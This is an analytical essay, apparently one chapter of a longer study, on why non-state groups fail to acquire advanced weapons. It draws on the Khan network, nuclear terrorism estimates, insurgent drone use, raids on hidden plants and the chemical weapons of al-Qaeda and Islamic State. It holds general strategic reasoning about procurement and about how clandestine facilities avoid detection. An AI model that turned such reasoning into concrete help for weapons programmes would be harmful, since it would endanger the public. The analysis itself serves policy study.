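Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become much harder for states to imitate over the past century. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighters despite having far better access to foreign technology. The Gillis attribute the difference to an exponential rise in complexity, which has raised the barriers to entry so far that imitation no longer saves time or money.

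In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gillis explained why modern weapons are hard to copy. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components. Much of the knowledge of how to make and assemble them is tacit and spread over so many people that kidnapping one key engineer would not help a country much. Stolen blueprints are incomplete and may be out of date. A small impurity in a casting can cause a disaster, and even a perfect part can corrode early if it sits next to the wrong metal. Software has similar problems. In War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the Gillis treat 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would have 59,000 defects.

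Complexity matters so much to a small workshop because each added part is another chance of failure. As a rough illustration, suppose each critical part of a machine has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, and one faulty part ruins the whole machine. A machine with twenty such parts works about 82 percent of the time, while one with a thousand works about once in 23,000 attempts. Real engineers do far better because they test parts and build in backups, but testing takes equipment, which requires more suppliers. A careful group could therefore make usable mortars but fail to build a jet engine. Even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable for a single-engine fighter, the Gillis write in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019).

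Political scientists mostly objected that a sufficiently determined country will succeed. Mauro Gilli answered with the example of China's aircraft engines. By 2019, China had worked on them since the 1980s and had invested more than $20 billion in the previous decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests. It has since fitted its own engines to its stealth fighter, so persistence did work, but it took some forty years and a legal industry that could hire and test openly.

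This argument is strongest for the most complex weapons. The political scientist Robert Farley replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that anti-proliferation treaties exist because technical barriers alone do not stop some weapons from spreading. He also noted that the Gillis do not discuss the arms trade at length. A buyer does not need to build a supply chain if somebody will sell its output as a package, and A. Q. Khan's network offered roughly that for uranium enrichment.

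### The Khan network

Khan learned about enrichment in the Netherlands, where he worked in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. He took back to Pakistan designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that do the enriching, and he knew which firms made the parts. Pakistan's government gave him a laboratory, a budget and protection. His agents ordered from Western companies what Pakistan could not make. Later he used similar contacts to sell the technology.

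Khan's known customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought $100 million worth of technology over ten years, including warhead designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. To fill such orders, the network built its own supply chain. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that investigators identified about half a dozen key workshops, which the network chose according to the component it wanted and the materials and equipment needed to make it. The best-known workshop belonged to SCOPE, a Malaysian company that said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Two Turkish businessmen reportedly supplied electronics and casings, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, later found that the network had been active in 12 countries,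 Reuters reported.

Libya got very little for its money. Khan first offered it centrifuges in 1984, and it began buying in earnest in the late 1990s. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported IAEA findings that by 2003 Libya had tons of uranium and some advanced equipment but had not enriched anything. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told the newspaper that the Libyans "weren't able to even get the centrifuges that they bought working". Libya was a sovereign state with oil revenue and a supplier who had already helped one country build the bomb, but it seems to have been short of engineers and workshops that could assemble the machines, adjust them and keep them running.

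Iran got much further with the same supplier. Inspectors at its enrichment site recognised a Dutch design that Iranian engineers had modified. The BBC correspondent Gordon Corera reports that an Iranian official there attributed the programme's surprising speed to information "off the internet", which Olli Heinonen of the IAEA knew was impossible. Khan's drawings and components had let Iran skip much difficult research, but Iran also had the universities, metalworking firms and large state nuclear organisation to use them. Even so, enrichment at Natanz began only in 2006, nearly two decades after Iran first dealt with the network in the late 1980s.

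The comparison is a bit unfair to Libya, which gave up after about six years of serious buying and might have learned with more time. Still, it suggests a purchased supply chain speeds up a country much more if it already has an industry. Almost any insurgency would start with less industry than Libya had.

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* recounts that on 4 October 2003 the German-flagged ship BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. The authorities seized the cargo. Libya renounced its weapons programmes that December and handed over evidence that led to the closure of the Malaysian operation. Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him immediately. Pakistan did not let the IAEA or the United States interview him,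 and he died in 2021.

The exposure was slow and incomplete. Another shipment of centrifuge components, from Turkey, reached Libya in March 2004, five months after the seizure, according to Business Recorder. Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the IAEA established only later that Libya had left things out of its first account. By then the network had also digitized a sophisticated weapon design, which Dawn says the agency considered a serious concern. Such a file is much easier to pass on than a factory, though Libya's experience suggests that most recipients could not do much with it.

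Khan's network relied on private middlemen who worked for profit, but all of its known customers were states, and the Pakistani state had paid for the expertise that the network sold. People still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders knew of the exports. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* describes a 2003 letter, allegedly from Khan to his wife, that reportedly says the Pakistani government approved his help to Iran, China and North Korea, though Khan had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. No public evidence shows that he supplied a terrorist group, and a group would also have needed somewhere to put a plant that even Libya could not run.

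### Acquiring the critical item

A group could avoid most of this by obtaining what the industry exists to make. For a nuclear weapon, that is the fissile material, which took up most of the Manhattan Project's budget. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, put its share of the work and money at 90 percent or more in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published by openparliament.ca. Like the experts whom Ackerman and Jacome cite, he thinks no plausible terrorist group could produce it.

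Stealing or buying the nuclear material would therefore remove most of the cost and the need for nearly all of the supply chain. Two American nuclear scientists, Zimmerman and Lewis, estimated that a skilled team that already had the material could build a crude weapon for under $10 million (Waterman, 2006, *No Real Terror A-Bomb Threat*). Aum or a large cartel could easily have paid that.

Whether a group could do the remaining work is disputed. *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Wier and Bunn, 2006) concludes that a well-organised and sophisticated group potentially could. It calls this one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but sees "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. Terrorists would need only one device that works once, whereas an army wants weapons that are safe to store, fit on a missile and work every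 time. Almost all of the more than a dozen nuclear-arms experts interviewed for Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) thought building a crude bomb would be extremely difficult but possible.

The political scientist John Mueller, the best-known sceptic, breaks the plot into about twenty hurdles, from finding a corrupt insider to keeping everyone quiet until the end, and the group has to clear them all. If each hurdle has an even chance of stopping the plot, the group succeeds about once in a million attempts. Some weapons scientists add that outsiders underestimate the engineering, which is close to the Gillis point about small faults.

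The multiplication is valid, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of clearing each hurdle. If that chance is 90 percent, the group succeeds about one time in eight. The hurdles are also not independent, since a group competent enough to clear the first ten will probably have better than even odds on the next. Bunn's 2006 model, with illustrative inputs, gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. At that rate, there would be about a 50 percent chance of no attack in twenty years, so the record since then does not refute him. It fits Mueller's view at least as well. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay from the same period, takes a position between them. It says the threat of a bomb built from acquired material is not insignificant, but is "greatly exaggerated" in two leading studies.

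Both camps agree that a group could not make the material, but they disagree about what would happen if the guards failed. Criminals who claim to sell such material are also unreliable suppliers. In the early 1990s Osama bin Laden allegedly tried to pay $1.5 million for a canister of uranium in Sudan, and Popular Science reports that he was apparently swindled. A buyer without laboratories or test equipment can hardly check what is in the canister, and he cannot take the seller to court. The critical item is much easier to acquire for some technologies than for others. Anyone with access to a finished AI model's weights, for instance, can copy them.

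### When shops sell the finished product

Commercial drones are the opposite case. The Gillis' earlier article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), argued that advanced military drones require laboratories, test sites, production plants and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields. It found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. An excerpt in The Diplomat, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), says that a single high-end drone such as the Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and concludes that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded.

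The forecast was badly wrong about armed groups. In Colombia the conflict monitor ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) lists 245 drone incidents in the Sahel and its neighbours from the first, in September 2023, to July 2026. New techniques now pass from one group to another in as little as two months. In March 2026 Tuareg rebels in Mali sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport.

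The Gillis assessed how hard it is to build and operate the drones that rich states wanted. They were right about those, since no group has built anything like a Reaper. But a fighter who launches a small drone from a few kilometres away does not need satellites or hundreds of analysts, and can buy the hard parts ready-made. Goxho (2026) writes that jihadist groups in the Sahel use cheap Chinese-made commercial drones. She cites a UN report that the Islamic State's West African branch imports spare parts commercially and reassembles them locally.

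Myanmar is probably the best-documented example. Resistance groups carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes between the 2021 coup and mid-2025, according to ACLED figures in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). At first the new groups could get hardly any guns or ammunition, but they could get farm drones, which people in the country already knew how to fly, and small quadcopters from online retailers, which came over the Thai or Chinese border fairly easily. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) also credits open-source knowledge and improvised production. Drones let the groups attack outposts they could not otherwise have attacked, but did not make up for the lack of mortars and artillery, which retailers do not sell.

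Even so, supply routes mostly limit how much of this groups can get. Lyammouri and Milnes modelled the Sahel attacks and judge that inventory, rather than capability, is likely limiting the groups. Ukraine, by comparison, had more than 500 companies making 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

States also still help these groups. Goxho reports that Ukrainian specialists train the Tuareg rebels. According to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa. Iran backs several of the most capable groups there.

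### The level of the open market

These cases suggest that a group without a sponsor can reach about the level of technology sold openly, plus whatever a small workshop can add. A discussion of drug cartels in Small Wars Journal similarly states that "drone markets shape malign use capabilities". The pattern fits FARC, which bought engines and built hulls around them; the Islamic State, which bought its quadcopters; and Aum, whose purchased equipment was good enough for a laboratory batch of sarin but not for a working plant.

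A product is openly sold if it has so many lawful buyers that one more attracts no attention, it works when it arrives, and spare parts are easy to find. Centrifuges could be bought from Khan, but they, like jet engines, fail nearly all of these tests. When a company turns a hard technology into a consumer product, the ceiling on what groups can achieve can rise quickly without any group becoming more skilled. For AI, it therefore matters which chips, computing services and finished models are on general sale.

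The rule also implies that a group should lose capability when it can no longer buy what it needs, and Myanmar is a partial test. In late 2024, at the junta's request, China began restricting exports of drones and other dual-use goods to the country, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). The cost of building a drone rose from $500 to $6,000, and resistance groups could no longer buy batteries, according to an account in ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*. ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance in January 2024, compared with five or six by the military. In February 2025 it recorded fewer than 40 by the resistance and nearly 50 by the military.

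The export limits cannot have caused all of the decline, because it began in early 2024, months before China acted. The military was also deploying better jammers. Zachary Abuza of the National War College in Washington thinks China slowed the buying but "certainly didn't stop it". He told DW that the groups now look for parts instead of whole drones, with people searching the electronics malls of southern China.

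## Why are factories and laboratories so easily lost to raids and strikes?

A group that manages to buy machines still needs a place to put them. Industrial plants are hard to hide and harder to move, and they usually yield nothing until construction is finished, so a single raid can destroy years of work. States lose plants this way too, though some have rebuilt.

### What makes a plant visible and costly to lose

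A large plant needs a lot of electricity, from either a grid connection or generators that burn fuel around the clock. Lorries bring in materials and take out waste. Building underground hides the machines, but the digging leaves rock outside the entrance, where satellites can photograph it.

Staff are probably the largest risk. Suppose each of 200 workers has a 1 percent chance per year of talking to the authorities, out of fear, greed or conscience. The chance that nobody talks in a given year is then about 13 percent, compared with about 89 percent for a dozen workers. Aum's leaders let only about a dozen people know about their weapons, and went without skills they needed.

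The money spent on a plant is at risk for a long time, because the plant earns nothing until it works. If soldiers find the plant in its fourth year, the group loses four years of spending, machines that it struggled to buy, and often the few people who knew how to run them. By contrast, a smuggling boat can pay for itself on its first trip, so a trafficker who loses one boat in three may still profit.

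Owners who suspect they are being watched cannot easily move a plant, and trying to can make things worse. During the Second World War, Germany depended on a plant in occupied Norway for heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set production back by only a few months. When Germany tried to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

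### The chance of finishing

Nobody has good data on how often governments find secret plants, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a plant takes five years to build, and each year there is a 30 percent chance that the authorities discover and destroy it. The chance that it survives all five years is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so a group would need about six attempts, on average, to finish one plant.

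| Chance of discovery each year | Finished after 2 years | Finished after 5 years | Finished after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

The time a site takes to build matters about as much as the risk of discovery in any one year. A poor group with little experience builds slowly, and every extra year is another chance for the authorities to find the site. The group could build faster by hiring more people and ordering more equipment, but that would raise the risk in each year.

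The calculation assumes that a plant is lost as soon as the authorities find it, but they may watch a site for years to learn who visits it or to act when the loss will hurt the group most. A group may therefore keep its plant for longer than the table implies and still produce nothing, because the government waited to act until the plant was nearly ready.

### Splitting the work

A group can try to reduce this risk by using many small sites. Suppose it has ten, each inconspicuous enough that the chance of losing it in a given year is only 10 percent. If they all do the same job and can work independently, about six will still be running after five years, even if the group replaces none of them. If each site does a different step and the product needs every step, all ten must survive, and the chance of that is about one in two hundred, far worse than the 17 percent for the single large plant.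 The real odds also depend on how the sites are linked, since one arrest can lead the police to the rest.

Some processes cannot be split across several sites. A nuclear reactor needs enough fuel in one place to keep a chain reaction going. Silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips, go through hundreds of steps over two or three months in a building with almost no dust in the air. A jet engine has to run whole on a test stand, and makes a lot of noise. The kinds of facility that outlawed groups do have, such as drug laboratories, mortar workshops and radio masts, are easy to split up. Whether AI training can be split depends mostly on how much the computers have to communicate.

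The radio network of Los Zetas, a cartel founded by deserters from Mexico's special forces, shows how well a divided structure can survive. Fox News' *Drug cartels in Mexico have a clandestine national radio network* reports that the Gulf cartel built it around 2006, when the Zetas were still its enforcers. The designer, Jose Luis Del Toro Estrada, used millions of dollars' worth of legally available equipment to cover most of Mexico's states and part of Guatemala. The cartel's boss in each territory paid for the local towers and radios. The network kept running after Del Toro pleaded guilty to a cocaine charge in Houston around 2009. The cartel also seems to have kidnapped experts. WFSU's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels' Private Phone Networks* (2011) reports that at least 13 communications technicians disappeared in north-eastern Mexico in two years, and no ransom was demanded for any of them.

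The Mexican military began dismantling the system in September 2011, when the navy took down 12 antennas in Veracruz state. In mid-November the army closed a smaller system in Coahuila, near the Texas border. In early December it announced that it had seized 167 antennas, more than 150 repeaters (devices that pick up a signal and send it on) and more than 1,400 radios. Analysts called the operations significant short-term victories. But the cartel had easily replaced equipment after earlier, smaller seizures, and a soldier said that when the authorities took down one antenna in Nuevo Laredo, a new one soon went up.

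A Mexican military official disputed the American description of a single network and said that the cartel ran separate local systems. Separate systems would be even easier to replace piece by piece. But structure alone does not explain why the radio network lasted. *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016) treats its six years of operation as a sign of how freely the group could operate across large areas. Scott Stewart, an analyst at the intelligence firm Stratfor, told WFSU that Mexican and American agents were certainly listening to the traffic, and that the authorities must have decided it was now more useful to cripple the system than to eavesdrop. The Zetas also put up bought equipment and manufactured nothing at these sites, so losing a mast cost them about the price of a new one.

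### Going underground

Tunnels are another way to survive an enemy who can strike anywhere on the surface. Zohar (2022), in *Non-State-Actors and the Subterranean Dimension*, finds that their main attraction is protection from bombardment, which became more important once states had aircraft. Armed groups rarely build isolated shelters. They link chambers and tunnels into systems that can run for many kilometres, which makes the whole system more resilient. But digging is risky and expensive. Most groups have made do with natural caves and simple hideouts, and the very few that built fortified bunkers mostly had strong foreign backing.

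Hamas built the most extensive of these systems. By August 2014 the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed the cross-border tunnels it had found (Watkins and James 2016), but Hamas kept digging. Morag (2025) writes in *Subterranean Warfare's Strategic Coming of Age* that virtually all of Hamas's strategic assets and capabilities are now underground. In October 2025, after two years of heavy bombing and ground fighting, Israel's defence minister said that about 60 percent of the tunnels still existed. Diggers can bypass a collapsed section with hand tools and concrete.

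The tunnels protected Hamas's leaders, fighters and stores for a long time, but they were much less useful for manufacturing. A workshop needs power, ventilation and a steady supply of materials, and Gaza was under siege. Rocket fire from Gaza dwindled as the war went on, even though much of the tunnel system remained intact.

The clearest case of a modern weapons plant inside a mountain is near Masyaf, in western Syria. The Israeli military says Iran ran it to supply precision missiles to Hezbollah and the Syrian government. Dawn's *Israel says it raided Syrian missile plant in September* (2025) reports that Israel says it had watched the site since construction began in 2017. The plant lay 70 to 130 metres underground, and The War Zone's *Inside Israel’s Commando Raid On Iran’s Underground Missile Factory In Syria* says Israel considered it almost impregnable from the air, so on 8 September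 2024 Israel landed about 120 soldiers by helicopter. They broke in, planted explosives, collected documents and left after about two and a half hours, and the explosives destroyed the plant. Israel says none of its soldiers was injured. Reported deaths on the other side range from 14 to 30.

Israel says the plant had produced at least two test missiles and was about to start full production, planned at 100 to 300 missiles a year. If so, the raid came after nearly seven years of building and just before the plant became fully productive. This account comes mostly from the Israeli military, which had an interest in describing an imminent threat. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 12, 2024* (2024) reports instead that Iran built the site in 2018 and that Hezbollah had been producing weapons there since, which would mean the plant was in use for several years. Either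 way, Hezbollah lost the plant in one night, even though one state paid for it, another hosted it and some of Syria's densest air defences surrounded it.

### When states lose plants

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Until then, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been "both directionless and disorganized", according to *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 study by the proliferation scholar Braut-Hegghammer (quoted by USC Dornsife). The study, based partly on interviews with Iraqi scientists, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

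Scholars still argue about whether the raid bought time. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* doubts it, partly because the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium. Iraq's ability to start again matters more for the question of exposure. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) reports that details of the resumed programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. A programme would be very unlikely to stay secret for ten years at a 30 percent yearly risk, so the risk for a state that controls its own territory must be much lower, or at least was in the 1980s. Iraq finally lost its programme because it lost a war and had to admit inspectors.

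On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, which American officials said was a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied it and cleared the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria did not rebuild, and there is no public evidence that it tried. It was much poorer than Iraq had been and had relied on a foreign partner for the difficult work. From 2011 it was also fighting a civil war, and for some years the Islamic State held the area around the site.

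Iran is the hardest case to interpret, partly because it is so recent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, expected the damage to be "very significant". Israel also killed at least ten senior nuclear scientists. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and within days Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) reported new damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. As in Gaza, tunnels protected stores better than production. A tunnel complex at Isfahan seems to have been the only target to escape serious damage in the 2025 strikes, and Arab News' *Much of Iran’s near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan* (2026) reported that Iran had stored almost half of its most highly enriched uranium there.

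In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged nuclear facilities (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*). Satellite analysts report some rebuilding at Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex that Israel has bombed at least twice since 2024 (The Times of Israel, *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*). The accounts may differ because Grossi was counting only the sites his agency inspects. They agree about enrichment, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* also found no sign of restoration at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan.

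Iran has kept digging, however. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) finds more building in 2026 than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site. Another complex is going up quickly inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz, though nobody outside Iran knows what it is for (Gulf News, *Iran’s mysterious underground complex*). Iran declared an enrichment plant in 2025 that the IAEA has never located (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Inspectors have no access to most of the other sites, so Iran may have recovered more than outsiders can see.

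### What rebuilding takes

Iraq could start over because it still had oil income, most of its scientists and a large territory where its own police controlled who came and went. Iran has all of these on a larger scale but has apparently not restored its enrichment plants, most likely because it cannot stop another strike. If it rebuilt in the open, it would be spending heavily on plants that Israel or the United States might bomb again before they were finished. Iran also cites American threats against its nuclear facilities as a reason for keeping inspectors out.

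Air defences stopped none of these attacks, but they made them harder to carry out. Israel needed months of planning and dozens of aircraft to destroy one plant at Masyaf. A police search or a single drone may be enough to shut down a rebel workshop, and a government can do that every week.

Deterrence, where a state has it, protects factories and laboratories better than air defence does. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, largely because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in return. Armed groups can have some of this power too. Hezbollah's rockets probably deterred Israel from attacking the group's arsenal in Lebanon between 2006 and 2023, but few groups have had a sponsor arm them so well.

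Most outlawed groups recover from losses by changing what they do. *Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt*, by Vasseur, Serena and colleagues, tracked 46 kinds of change in the alliances, organisation, tactics and equipment of 15 groups, including Los Zetas, Hamas and FARC. The groups adapted quickly after they emerged and kept adapting for as long as they lasted, although the sample contains only groups that survived at least ten years. Members who escape a raid can easily take new tactics and alliances with them, and losing these does little damage, whereas a factory is hard to move and a serious loss. To limit adaptation, the study recommends that armies restrict groups' access to military and technological equipment and their ability to seize and hold terrain.

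## Does a safe haven remove the limit?

Land that the authorities cannot enter would ease most of the problems described so far. A group that held it could run a plant for years, let its engineers fail and try again, and take deliveries without disguising each one. Two jihadist groups have had such a haven. The Taliban government protected al-Qaeda in Afghanistan until late 2001, and Islamic State ruled cities in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017. Both groups were interested in weapons of mass destruction, but neither got beyond crude chemical weapons.

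### Will and capability

Governments often use "safe haven" for any lawless place. In *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, Arsenault and Bacon (2014) use it only for a place where a group can train, recruit, raise money and communicate with little fear of the authorities. They class areas where the group regularly fights as conflict zones instead. When they wrote, at least 39 of the 58 groups on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations had a haven.

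They classify havens by how willing and able the host government is to expel the group. They judge this separately for each group, so a single country can contain several kinds of haven. Their main example is Pakistan, where they treat the army as the decision-maker.

| Does the host want the group gone? | Could it expel the group? | Kind of haven | Example in Pakistan in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
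| No | Yes | Government-sponsored | Afghan Taliban, Haqqani Network |
| No | No | Government-enabled | Lashkar-e-Tayyiba |
| Yes | No | Contested | Pakistani Taliban |
| Yes | Yes | No haven | |

A state's ability to remove a group has to be judged separately for each group, as Lashkar-e-Tayyiba shows. The Pakistani army built it up to use against India, and its 200-acre headquarters was outside Lahore, in the part of the country that the state controls best. But Lashkar-e-Tayyiba also ran schools and ambulances and recruited from the same districts as the army, and Arsenault and Bacon judged that the army could no longer remove it by force even if it wanted to.

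They also report an argument that terrorist groups tend to avoid the most broken states, partly because rival militias are a danger there and partly because these states lack banks, transport and other basic services. Pakistan and Kenya have more to offer than Afghanistan or Somalia. A group that only wants to train fighters can put up with poor services, but they may rule out a factory, since a place where nobody will interfere with a plant usually also lacks people who can supply or repair it.

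### Al-Qaeda under the Taliban

Arsenault and Bacon count Sudan and pre-2001 Afghanistan among the few large havens that a state has openly sponsored. Osama bin Laden moved from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996, so al-Qaeda spent most of a decade under friendly governments. In 1998 he called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. According to Dass's *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, al-Qaeda wanted them mainly to deter the United States and to offset American and Israeli arsenals. Bin Laden was wary of using them because he worried about how ordinary Muslims would react.

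Bin Laden supervised the nuclear effort himself, but Dass concludes that it never got past procurement. In 1998 German police arrested one of his aides, who was trying to buy enriched uranium. In 2001 a charity founded by Pakistani nuclear scientists offered its help, and one of the founders, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, met bin Laden. Mahmood later said that what al-Qaeda had might work in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, but could not produce a nuclear explosion. Aimen Dean, a member of the weapons programme who became a British agent, says that to waste the CIA's time, al-Qaeda spread rumours that it had warheads.

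The anthrax project was more serious. Ayman al-Zawahiri, a physician who became bin Laden's deputy, ran it separately from everything else. In 1999 he used a Pakistani government microbiologist, who attended conferences and visited laboratories abroad but delivered only a rough design for a laboratory. The following year Zawahiri replaced him with Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army medical officer with a biochemistry degree from California, who worked in a laboratory in Kandahar. According to Dass, Sufaat had not developed a disease-causing strain when the American-led invasion, which began in October 2001, forced him to flee. He tried to start again in Indonesia, but the contact he needed at a microbiology institute refused to help, and the authorities arrested Sufaat soon afterwards.

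The third effort, on crude poisons, was spread over several training camps whose leaders chose what to work on. The best-known camp took four or five trainees at a time, under an Egyptian chemical engineer who considered nuclear and biological weapons a "waste of time". They tested their products on rabbits and dogs. Al-Qaeda budgeted between $2,000 and $4,000 for this work, roughly one ten-thousandth of the $30 million or so that the CIA later estimated it spent each year before the September 2001 attacks. Aum's sarin plant alone cost about $30 million, according to a United Nations report.

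American forces who searched al-Qaeda's compounds after the invasion found laboratories, videotapes of experiments, and papers on chemical and biological warfare that included plans to make nerve agents, according to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025). Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy that works for the US government, draws a much more alarming conclusion than Dass does. In her account, al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability, but failed because the United States destroyed its haven and then hunted its specialists for twenty years. She also writes that the group had obtained anthrax strains. This need not contradict Dass, since a strain may be harmless, as Aum's was.

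Harmouch's argument is reasonable for anthrax, because Sufaat had only about a year in his laboratory and nobody knows what he would have produced in five. It is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because al-Qaeda was not trying to make the nuclear material itself, and the people who might have sold it were not in Afghanistan. Taliban protection could not give al-Qaeda a uranium industry. It did give the group room to run a chemical weapons programme comparable to Aum's, but al-Qaeda's leaders spent only a few thousand dollars on theirs.

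### Islamic State's arms industry

When Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, it gained a large university, oil wells, machine shops, and a population to tax. King's College London's yearly estimates of the group's income for 2014 to 2016 add up to between $2.5 billion and $4.5 billion, more than South Africa's bomb programme probably cost.

In November 2016, soon after Iraqi forces retook parts of eastern Mosul, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, visited Islamic State workshops there and in nearby towns. It described a centrally managed industry. Different workshops made mortars, shells and rockets to the same specifications, so parts and ammunition were interchangeable, and the group's inspectors recorded output and quality on standard forms. The organisation estimated that Islamic State had made tens of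 thousands of rockets and mortar rounds in the months before the battle for the city.

The materials came largely from abroad. Conflict Armament Research traced many of them to the Turkish market, where buyers working for the group repeatedly bought the same products in bulk and sent them over the border. For rifles and most ammunition, Islamic State relied on what others had made. Conflict Armament Research later studied more than 40,000 recovered items and found that most of the weapons and ammunition came from China, Russia and eastern Europe. Fighters had captured much of this from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, and some had been diverted from supplies that the United States and Saudi Arabia bought for Syrian rebels.

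No other non-state group is known to have made weapons so consistently on this scale. The IRA's mortar workshops made far fewer. But Islamic State was mass-producing an old kind of weapon, and it depended on shops in a neighbouring country for the ingredients. Holding territory helped groups make more and better versions of what they could already make, but there is no sign that it enabled them to develop harder technologies.

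### Islamic State's chemical weapons

The chemical programme shows the effect of territory more clearly, because the same organisation had tried to use chemical weapons before it held territory. In 2006 and 2007 Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq added hijacked industrial chlorine to vehicle bombs. The programme then lapsed for about six years, while American and Iraqi forces, and Sunni tribes that had turned against the group, nearly destroyed the organisation. After capturing Mosul, Islamic State made its own sulfur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War, and fired it in shells and rockets. Dass writes that no terrorist group had previously developed a chemical warfare agent and combined it with a projectile.

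Controlling a city helped most with recruiting. Salih al-Sabawi, who started the programme, had worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons complex and had belonged to the group since 2005. But Suleiman al-Afari, who later supervised production, was a government geologist with no previous connection to it. When Islamic State took over his ministry's offices in Mosul, it offered him the job, and he accepted because he was afraid of losing his salary. "They had become the government and we now worked for them," he said after his capture. Aum had to convert its scientists to a religion before they would make weapons, and al-Qaeda approached specialists one by one, whereas Islamic State could recruit from the civil service it had taken over.

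Dass counts 76 chemical attacks by Islamic State, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. Chlorine was used in 28 of them and sulfur mustard in 17, and the agent in the other 31 is unspecified. The mustard was simpler and of lower quality than what armies make, and the attacks did little physical damage. Al-Afari said that the aim was to frighten enemy troops and that he never thought the quality "was ever at such a dangerous level". In the 1980s, Iraq's government made sulfur mustard by the ton and killed large numbers of Iranian soldiers with it. Islamic State could not match that quality thirty years later, even though it was working in the same country with some of that government's former staff.

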